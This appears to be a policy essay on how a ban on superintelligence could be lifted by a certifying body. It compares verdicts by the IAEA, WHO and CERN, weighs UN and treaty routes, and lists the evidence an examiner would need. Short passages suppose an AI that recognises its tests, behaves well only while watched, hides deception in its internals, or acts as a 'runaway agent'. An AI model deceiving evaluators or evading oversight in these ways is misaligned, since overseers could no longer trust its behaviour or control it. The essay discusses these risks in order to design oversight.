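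A ban on superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be, so the paper helps the ban's supporters less than they might expect. By the paper's reasoning, scientific uncertainty counts somewhat against a ban, and governments should start by collecting evidence. Supporters can reply that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. That is a good reason to treat it differently from other AI, but its strength depends on how likely such a mistake is, which nobody can measure.

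The sceptics have a similar difficulty. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, governments cannot use such an estimate to justify a ban, but a developer seeking approval could never show that the probability was below 0.1% either. If the burden of proof is on developers, the ban would therefore stay in place indefinitely.

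The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, discusses the Report's evidence dilemma and argues that carefully tailored policy can speed up scientific understanding. Casper and colleagues want process rules to do something similar. Both camps could probably support giving a certifier more information, even if they disagreed about what it should do when that information was not enough to judge whether a system was safe.

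People from both camps, including Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor, helped to write the Report. If a law asked them for a verdict without saying who had the burden of proof and how much evidence was enough, they would probably disagree about those questions before looking at any system.

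## How other international bodies give safety verdicts

Scientists at other international bodies have had to answer yes or no to disputed safety questions, and their methods show what a verdict on superintelligence would need. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model for assessment without a verdict, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have all given verdicts.

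### The release of water from Fukushima

After the 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its operator, TEPCO, stored contaminated water in more than a thousand tanks. TEPCO's treatment system, ALPS, removes most of the radioactive material but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government announced that TEPCO would dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over several decades. Japan and the IAEA signed terms of reference for a safety review that July, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Publication of the IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review* (2023).

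The reviewers had to judge only whether the plan was consistent with existing international safety standards. These include a limit of 1 millisievert a year on the extra radiation that such activities may give a member of the public. TEPCO's *Release of Comprehensive Report on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Safety Review* (2023) lists the three parts of the review: protection and safety, the work of Japan's regulator, and independent sampling and analysis. The sampling let the reviewers check TEPCO's figures. Their task force combined IAEA staff with independent experts from countries including China, South Korea and Russia, according to TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

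On 4 July 2023, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, gave Japan's prime minister the results of the agency's review of Japan's plan to release treated water. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety of "ALPS Treated Water"*, the reviewers found the plan consistent with the standards and expected the release to have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". This was a clear yes, which neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel has given. But according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, the IAEA report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's policy. The IAEA (2023) also disclaimed responsibility for any consequences of using the report.

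Some readers lost the distinction almost at once. ExchangeMonitor headlined its 2023 article *IAEA gives blessing to Fukushima plan to discharge treated water*, although the article explains that final approval lay with Japan's government. Three days after the report came out, the British Foreign Office's *IAEA Report on the Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge* (2023) welcomed it as demonstrating that the plans "are safe and consistent with internationally accepted nuclear safety standards". The reviewers had found consistency with standards and a negligible impact, which the Foreign Office together called "safe".

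The IAEA's finding was not binding. Japan's own nuclear regulator gave the legal approval, and TEPCO began the release on 24 August 2023. China banned all Japanese seafood the same day, even though a Chinese expert had served on the task force. Chinese officials objected that the report did not fully reflect the views of all the experts, and that Japan had asked the IAEA to examine only the option Japan had already chosen, leaving out alternatives such as longer storage. Japan announced its policy about three months before it signed the terms of reference, which supports the complaint about scope. Scientists advising the Pacific island states had wanted more data before any release. South Korea's government accepted the IAEA's findings but kept an older ban on seafood from the Fukushima region.

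The IAEA kept checking after it gave its verdict. Grossi set up an office at the plant so that staff could monitor the water before, during and after its release. The task force returned in October 2023 to inspect the discharge equipment. According to the IAEA, the task force found the discharge consistent with the standards in its first full report after the release began. China agreed to start easing its ban only in September 2024, in a deal that let its own scientists take part in sampling under the IAEA. It readmitted seafood from most of Japan in June 2025, then reportedly stopped the trade again that November during a dispute over Taiwan. Access to the water evidently did more to satisfy China than the report had, but neither could settle a disagreement that was partly about other issues.

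### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty-like set of rules that nearly every country has accepted, the event must be extraordinary, must put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and must potentially require a coordinated international response (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). These criteria include no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum count of cases or deaths.

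The rules separate the advisers from the person who decides. Under the version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the steps are as follows:

1. The Director-General reviews the evidence and consults the country with the outbreak.
2. If they agree that it is an emergency, he asks a committee of outside experts what he should recommend to governments. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he takes the question of whether it is an emergency through the committee procedure as well.
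3. The affected country may put its case to the committee, but it may not delay the meeting to do so.
4. The Director-General decides, and sends every country his decision with the supporting evidence and the committee's membership and views.

He also picks the committee from a roster of experts, and its members should include at least one whom an affected country has nominated.

WHO's Director-General can overrule its emergency committee. The committee met on 21 July 2022 to discuss monkeypox and "did not reach a consensus", according to WHO (2022). The European Conservative's *WHO Declares Monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* reported that members split nine to six against declaring an emergency. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022) describes this as the first declaration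 without the committee's endorsement since the system began. A rule requiring scientific consensus would have prevented the declaration.

In May 2026 Tedros declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an emergency without waiting for a committee to meet. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains how the outbreak met each part of the definition. The Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Tedros acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the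 Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

WHO has little power to obtain evidence or enforce its findings. It depends heavily on what governments report, and if a country refuses its help, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. An emergency declaration leads to temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These are "non-binding advice" and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

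The WHO Director-General can declare an emergency on limited evidence because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed epidemic. For a ban on superintelligence, wrongly lifting the ban would be the more dangerous error, so ending an emergency is a better comparison than declaring one. The Director-General may end an emergency when the event no longer meets the definition, after the same committee procedure. The affected country may propose this and argue for it, much as a company might apply for the ban to end.

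Epidemiologists consider an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the 21 days for which they monitor people exposed to the virus. Kenya and Nigeria were both counting down the 42 days in November 2026. A similar period without incidents would be much weaker evidence that an AI system is safe, because the system could behave well until the period ended.

### WHO's list of approved medicines and vaccines

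WHO also judges individual products. UNICEF and other international agencies buy medicines and vaccines for countries whose own regulators may have too few staff to examine them thoroughly. Through a programme called *prequalification*, WHO tells these buyers which products meet its standards for quality, safety and efficacy.

A manufacturer applies to WHO and submits a file of evidence. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the file, and inspectors visit the factory. WHO may also have laboratories test samples. WHO adds products that pass to a public list and can remove them later. In 2004, for example, it delisted several generic HIV medicines after inspectors found problems at the laboratories that had compared them with the original drugs.

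Manufacturers don't have to let the inspectors in, but one that refuses cannot get on the list and loses a large market. This is an easy way to secure access, and it might work for an AI certifier if a certificate were the only way to get something companies badly wanted, such as permission to build.

Prequalification strongly influences what international agencies buy, but governments still decide which products to allow in their own countries. Under the amended health regulations, a government may ask WHO for a manufacturer's file during an emergency to do its own review. WHO must share the file within 30 days if the manufacturer consents.

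WHO prequalification has all seven parts of a safety certificate, including an applicant and a way to withdraw approval. It also relies on national regulators to oversee production between WHO's visits, so WHO accepts a vaccine only if it considers the producing country's regulator competent. An international certifier of superintelligence would probably need the same support, and few countries have an agency that could provide it.

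### The fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which opened in 2008, is the closest precedent for the ban, because critics feared that a machine that had never run could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. Some thought its collisions might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Others worried about *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

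CERN's management asked a panel of independent experts whether collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) were safe, and in 2003 the panel concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". The management later commissioned an update from five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion.

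Their main argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. More than 3 × 10²² of these high-energy particles have hit the Earth since it formed, while each of the collider's two largest detectors would record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its planned lifetime. The Earth has therefore survived roughly 150,000 times as many collisions as the two detectors would record together.

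Ellis and colleagues addressed a gap in this argument. A black hole created by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one from the collider might be slow enough to stay. If the black holes created by cosmic rays had an electric charge, the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them regardless of their speed. If they were neutral, they would still have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any dangerous ones would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see old white dwarfs and neutron stars.

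For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied instead on measurements from an earlier American collider. These suggested that heavy-ion collisions behave like an extremely hot furnace, in which a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube. The team also planned to check this model during the new collider's first heavy-ion runs.

The president of CERN's governing council then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 outside scientists, for an independent opinion. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the study in detail. According to CERN, the committee unanimously agreed with their findings. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* limited the verdict on black holes to this machine. According to the report, the argument from white dwarfs would need further work before anyone applied it to colliders of much higher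 energy.

Neither Ellis and colleagues nor the committee stated what level of risk would be acceptable. They did not need to, since they considered the catastrophe excluded. Their implicit test was whether the collider would do anything that nature had not already done many times without harm.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and two colleagues later pointed out a limit to verdicts of this kind. An argument that a disaster is virtually impossible may itself contain a mistake. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, however tiny the risk calculated in the argument. Both probabilities would be far higher for an unproven safety argument about superintelligence.

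Most of the scientists who wrote or reviewed the study had ties to CERN, and particle physicists generally wanted the collider to open. This conflict of interest mattered less than it would for an AI company, because the argument rested mainly on published physics and astronomy. A sceptical physicist elsewhere could check it without access to the laboratory.

### What the courts did about the collider

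Opponents of the collider went to court in several countries. Walter Wagner, whom Physics World describes as a trained nuclear physicist, and his colleague Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it from starting. A federal judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because she found that the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply.

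An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. The judges added that the American government did not control the collider, so an order against that government would not have removed the danger.

The European Court of Human Rights refused in August 2008 to order an emergency halt to CERN's collider experiments. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to use its influence at CERN to stop them. The judges held that, however large the disaster she feared, she still had to explain coherently how the collider could cause it. They reasoned that otherwise anyone could block any research by predicting a terrible enough outcome.

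None of these courts held a trial on whether the physicists were right. They put the burden of proof on the critics, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would require the opposite. A legislature that wants developers to carry that burden would have to say so in the law, since judges are unlikely to shift it just because the possible harm is enormous.

### Whether superintelligence has an equivalent

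The table sets the four kinds of verdict beside the one that the statement asks for.

| Verdict | Question | Standard | Access | Who decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA on Fukushima | Is the plan consistent with safety standards? | Existing IAEA standards | Site visits and samples, at Japan's invitation | The IAEA made the finding; Japan made the decision | None in law |
| WHO on an emergency | Does the outbreak meet the definition? | A written definition without numbers | Mostly what governments report | The Director-General, after advice | Non-binding recommendations |
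| WHO prequalification | Does the product meet WHO's standards? | Published standards | Company files, factory inspections and samples | WHO lists; each country authorises | Guides purchases by international agencies |
| CERN on the collider | Could the collisions cause a catastrophe? | No written one; comparison with nature | Open scientific evidence | Physicists made the finding; CERN decided | None in law |
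| Safe superintelligence | Will it be done "safely and controllably"? | None | None | Nobody named | The ban may end |

The easiest practice to copy is separating the safety finding from the policy decision. The Report and the UN Panel already leave policy to governments, so either could judge whether a standard had been met without telling a government to lift the ban. The reaction to the Fukushima review suggests that politicians and journalists would still confuse the finding with the decision. The law could reduce this confusion by stating that the ban stays in force after a positive finding until the legislature votes to lift it.

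The IAEA's reviewers could compare a radiation dose with a limit derived from decades of research on radiation and health, and WHO's assessors can compare a tablet with a published specification. A standard for safe superintelligence would be much harder to write, because an examiner would not know what to measure.

CERN's physicists could judge their collisions safe without a written standard because more violent collisions already happen in nature. Anyone assessing a superintelligence would have to reason from less capable systems to a more capable one, because every AI system that people have safely controlled so far was less capable than a superintelligence would be. Companies and governments already outperform any individual, and people mostly keep them under control. But these institutions consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, so their record is weak evidence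 about a machine that does not depend on people.

WHO's definition of an emergency shows that experts can apply a standard that has no numerical thresholds, and a law could define controllability in similarly general terms. But a loose standard is better suited to a verdict that triggers precautions than to one that lifts them.

Continued checking also depends on being able to stop the activity being checked. TEPCO can stop releasing the water if the IAEA finds a problem in it. CERN can switch off the collider, but that would not have helped if a dangerous black hole had already formed, so the physicists needed a very strong argument beforehand. A certifier of superintelligence would also need a very strong argument beforehand, but would not have the kind of evidence CERN had.

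A drafter can still follow the IAEA in asking a narrower question. Examiners could judge whether a company's computer security, shutdown procedures or test reports meet a published standard long before anyone could judge whether a superintelligence would be safe. WHO's three-month limit would also be useful, because when an approval lapses unless renewed, those who want to continue must get it renewed.

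Several such findings would not add up to the consensus that the statement demands, but each would be a verdict on something examiners can inspect. The IAEA was able to give a verdict on Fukushima within two years because its statute authorises it to write safety standards, and it had been writing them for decades. Neither the Report nor the UN Panel has the job of writing safety standards.

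## Changing the mandates so that a verdict is possible

Neither the UN Panel nor the Report has a mandate to certify anything, but there are several ways to give them one. The easiest ways require only the scientists' agreement and would produce a verdict without legal force. A verdict binding on governments would require the consent of countries that currently oppose international control of AI.

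| Route | Who must agree | Force of a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The UN Panel publishes a thematic brief | The Panel's members | None in law |
| The General Assembly gives the Panel a new task | A majority of the countries voting | None in law, but governments would have asked for it |
| The General Assembly rewrites the Panel's terms in 2027–28 | A majority, or two-thirds if the change affects the budget or concerns peace and security | Binds the UN's own bodies; only a recommendation to governments |
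| The Report's next edition includes a verdict | The chair | None in law |
| Countries refer to either body in their own laws | Each legislature | Binding in that country |
| The Security Council orders it | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | Binding on all UN members |
| Governments write a new treaty | Each government that joins | Binding on those governments |

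### A thematic brief under the present mandate

The UN Panel decides for itself when to publish a thematic brief, so it could issue one on superintelligence without asking any government. It is allowed to analyse only existing research, which makes a positive verdict harder to reach than a negative one. The Panel could state now that no published research shows how to keep a superintelligence under control. To say that a particular company could build one safely, the Panel would need evidence from the company's own files.

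A company could get around this by publishing its safety case and inviting outside researchers to test it. Their papers would then count as existing research, and the Panel could review them. But the company would still choose what to publish, and it would have good reasons to leave out details that might help thieves or competitors.

More briefs are coming, and Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) reports that the Panel will consider the results of the Global Dialogue when writing them. Governments that want a brief on superintelligence can therefore start by raising the subject at the Dialogue.

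### A new task from the General Assembly

The Panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, but the resolution that created it has no procedure for assigning them. Governments can make requests when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, but a request from the Assembly itself would require a new resolution.

Under the UN Charter, most General Assembly resolutions need a majority of the countries that vote yes or no, but budget questions and recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds. Supporters of a ban should plan on needing two-thirds, because a certifier would cost money and they could hardly argue that a technology they fear might cause human extinction is unrelated to peace and security.

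The Second Committee's vote of 79 to 57 on AI governance in November 2026 would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority, which would have required 91 of the 136 votes.

The Assembly could more easily pass a smaller request, asking the Panel to report each year on whether scientists broadly agree that somebody could build a superintelligence safely and, if they do not, what divides them. Such a report would be an assessment, so it would fit the present mandate. It would also address the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "broad scientific consensus", if that phrase refers to scientists' opinions. It would not establish whether a particular project was safe.

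### The review of the Panel's terms in 2027–28

In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided that it might reconsider the Panel's terms during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The occasion is a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that promised the Panel. This is the natural time to add certification, and three parts of the resolution would have to change:

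- The Panel's task of analysing existing research would have to include examining named systems.
- The instruction to support the Panel "within existing resources" would have to give way to a budget.
- The non-military limit would have to go if the Panel were to examine defence projects.

The instruction to be non-prescriptive could probably stay.

Reopening the terms is risky for the Panel's supporters. The resolution refers to the "continuation" of the terms, so governments that dislike the Panel could use the review to narrow or end its work. The Assembly is also not required to act, and the resolution does not specify what happens to the Panel if the Assembly doesn't.

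The negotiations in 2025 suggest that governments will resist a stronger mandate. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes how one proposal was weakened in successive drafts. In June the negotiators envisaged an Assembly resolution on AI governance, but this proved contentious, and by mid-July they had replaced it with negotiations on a "declaration reflecting common understandings". The final text, adopted in late August, only asks the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to consult governments on common understandings, as an input to the review. The United States let that version pass by consensus, but it might well have opposed the earlier ones.

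Even a perfect new mandate from the General Assembly could not make a company give the Panel access to its superintelligence project or make a government respect the Panel's conclusions. The Assembly could tell the Panel to examine such projects, because it can instruct the UN's own bodies, appoint experts and set budgets. But its resolutions to governments are mostly recommendations.

### How a certificate could become binding

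The UN Security Council can issue orders binding on all UN members if it finds a threat to international peace. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents to explain how their draft treaty might work. The Council set up inspectors to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea for a nuclear test, although North Korea had already left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

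In principle, the Security Council could forbid the development of superintelligence until the Panel, or the Council's own inspectors, had certified a project. The resolution that limits the Panel to civilian AI does not bind the Council, so the ban could cover military projects too. But any permanent member could veto it, including the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

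A country could also give the Panel's findings legal force on its own, without the agreement of the Panel or the UN. Its legislature could ban the development of superintelligence and allow the government to propose lifting the ban only after the Panel has published a positive finding. The law should keep the ban in place if the General Assembly abolishes the Panel or changes its terms, which it could do in 2027–28 without considering that country's law.

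National laws are probably the easiest way to a binding result, but they don't bind developers in other countries. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, they think developers in other countries would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but they explain why campaigners want an international agreement.

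### What the Report would need

The Report rests on summit promises and British support, so it has no legal mandate to amend. Its chair could include a verdict on superintelligence in the next edition without a vote, but that verdict, like any review article, would have no legal force.

To turn the Report into a certifier, governments would have to create several things the UN Panel already has, including a founding document, a procedure for appointing members and fixed terms of office. They would also need an organisation that can sign contracts, hold companies' confidential data and answer for its decisions in court. At present, arrangements of this kind would have to go through the host institutions.

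The participating governments could do this in three ways:

- They could announce the new task in a declaration at the Geneva summit in June 2027. This would be quick, but it would be a political promise that any of them could drop.
- Britain could pass a law that makes the secretariat a certifying agency. Its verdicts could then have legal force in Britain, but other countries would have little reason to defer to a British agency.
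- They could move the Report into an existing international organisation or write a treaty for it. They will have to discuss its long-term home in any case.

A treaty among the Report's supporters would be easier to negotiate than a worldwide one because no hostile government would take part, but for the same reason it would not bind the United States or the companies based there.

### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

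Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the fullest draft of a new treaty. Its 15 articles ban the development of superintelligence, require governments to keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities, and forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers had already exceeded that limit for some well-known models by 2025. Training with more than 10²² operations needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site.

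The agreement has two main institutions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body monitors chips and training, tests new models and proposes changes to the limits. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General and can recall them at any time.

#### Who may change or end the restrictions

The rules for changing the agreement depend on what the change is.

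In an emergency, the Director-General can change the computing limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either member of the Council can veto any decision by the Technical Body, so neither the United States nor China could loosen the limits against the other's wishes. The Director-General may also exempt activities they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to the same veto. These exemptions, issued by a single official, are the closest thing in the draft to a safety certificate.

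Changing the articles themselves requires a formal amendment, which takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The Council must send its proposals to all the other member countries with an explanation. Those countries have no vote, but they may suggest amendments of their own, which the Council is "not obligated to adopt", and attend a review conference every three years.

An exemption would probably not be enough for a superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because this definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its intentions, a developer who proved that its system would never harm anyone would still have built something that Article I forbids. The United States and China would have to amend the agreement before allowing such a system.

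The agreement has no expiry date, so the ban would stay until both of them wanted it to end. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it tried to build a superintelligence, other members could still act against it, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

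In the part of their paper that explains the plan, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. These include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an "established consensus" that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but here too nobody has the job of deciding whether the consensus exists. And since the conditions are not in the articles, the United States and China could legally lift the ban whenever they agreed to, even without evidence.

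#### Why the United States and China would be in charge

Scher and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that most frontier AI development happens in the two countries and that no agreement would work without both. Neither trusts the other, so each gets its own inspectors and a veto. A small Council can also update the agreement faster as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions, and they leave room for more Council members.

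The arrangement would make it hard for either country to lift the ban for its own advantage. But if the two governments agreed to build a superintelligence together, they could lift the ban over the objections of everyone else, including the scientists and citizens whose agreement the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

A drafter could reduce this danger by giving a role to one of the two scientific bodies. For instance, the Council might be able to amend Article I only after the UN Panel had published a positive finding. Each country would keep its veto, but they could not end the ban without evidence. The addition would also need a rule that only a wider vote of the member countries could change it, because otherwise the Council could delete it by consensus like any other clause.

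Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore describes a gradual path to it. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify.

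### Military projects without a certifier

The UN Panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, which would leave some of the most worrying projects without a certifier. An army might also retrain a system for war after the Panel had certified it for civilian use, and the certificate would not cover the retrained version.

Governments would probably exempt their own military projects from a ban. A company that expected to fail the Panel's examination would then have a reason to move its project under a defence contract.

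The two kinds of project are also getting harder to tell apart. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The MIRI draft avoids the problem on paper, because Article I forbids member governments to develop superintelligence "by any means", but compliance may be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, and they rely partly on whistleblowers to report secret projects.

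### The diplomacy of 2026

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Governments still have not agreed on who should check AI systems.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most capable AI systems. France, which called the meeting, wanted countries to write common rules through the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the United States and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also rejected the idea that rapid progress is a reason to pause, and Russia's delegate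 wanted each country to decide its own controls. With the United States and Russia both opposed, a binding order from the Council looks impossible for now.

Some company leaders went further than the American government. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. This is very close to the burden of proof that supporters of the ban want. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation systems that would let governments assess the most advanced models. Neither appears to have proposed an international body with the power to refuse permission.

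Yoshua Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI at the meeting, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments that oppose a stronger mandate for the Panel could cite the co-chair's speech as a sign of how the Panel would use that mandate.

The same month, Donald Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. That deal resembles an early step on MIRI's path and shows that the American government will make AI agreements with China when they are limited enough.

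#### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

Smaller groups of countries have gone further. In September, more than 20 leaders, including some from Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Such an institution would be the most obvious place for a certifier.

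On 9 November France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a later list of nine governments, including Britain and Japan. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is on either list.

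Signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and independent evaluators. They also promise that developers will be able to shut models down, even during training. The framework could help supply the written standard that safety certificates most lack. But developers commit to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and national authorities decide which safety standards apply. The declaration names an existing network of government AI testers as a partner but doesn't mention the UN Panel or the Report. The French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

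Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The summit's call to action, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Many developing countries may want access to AI at least as much as limits on it.

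Guterres did not ask for the Panel to provide this oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and he spoke of independent oversight separately. He also has little time left to promote the idea, because his term ends on 31 December 2026, almost 11 months before his deadline.

#### The calendar for 2027

The Panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A Dialogue lasts at most two days and makes no binding decisions, and its co-chairs write a summary. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, matters more for the Panel's mandate because its co-chairs must hold consultations before the review.

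A government that wants the Panel to certify superintelligence should therefore propose this before May, so that the co-chairs can raise it in those consultations. The Geneva summit in June would be the time to propose a similar task for the Report. The General Assembly's session opens in September, and Guterres's deadline falls two months later.

The United States will probably oppose a certifying role for the Panel at every stage, and it could insist on a vote, as it did in February 2026. It cannot veto an Assembly resolution, but it could refuse to let American companies take part, which would leave the Panel very little to certify.

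## The access, staff and decision rules a certifier would need

The Report and the UN Panel review existing research. Neither has a laboratory, staff who test models or a secure place to keep a company's secrets, so even a company that wanted a certificate would have nowhere to send its evidence. A new mandate would authorize them to judge a superintelligence project, but they would still need access to the project, people to examine it and rules for reaching a verdict.

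### What an examiner would have to see

Because a superintelligence would probably recognise its tests, the examiner would need evidence from inside the company.

| Evidence | Why the examiner needs it | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its internal activity | To look for deception that its answers would not reveal | The developer |
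| Training records | To learn what the developer rewarded, and so what goals the system may have picked up | The developer |
| Internal incident reports | To see what has already gone wrong | The developer, which may publish some |
| Unreleased models | The ban covers development, so the system in question would not be on sale | The developer, and any testers it invites |
| The full log of safety tests | To count the failed attempts as well as the clean ones | The developer |
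| Monitoring and shutdown systems | To check that people could notice trouble and stop it | The developer, and any testers it invites |

Outsiders usually get *black-box access*, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called for deeper access in its preliminary report, citing *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others.

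A certifier that received incident reports from every developer could spot patterns that individual companies miss. In its September brief on OpenAI's runaway agents, the Panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

Unreleased models are the hardest for a certifier to inspect, because outsiders may not know they exist. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. A law that let examiners inspect only released products would therefore miss the systems closest to superintelligence.

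The examiner could work on the company's premises or take a copy of the model away. Taking a copy would let the examiner test without the company watching, but anyone who stole it would have a dangerous system without the safeguards. Working on site avoids that risk but leaves the company in charge of the computers, so it could show the examiner a different version from the one it uses. To guard against this, the examiner could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and check it again later. Working on site is probably better for a superintelligence, because a theft could be impossible to undo.

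### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing so far to such an examination. The evaluators assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters here because AI that improves AI is one possible route to superintelligence.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not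 have surprised them.

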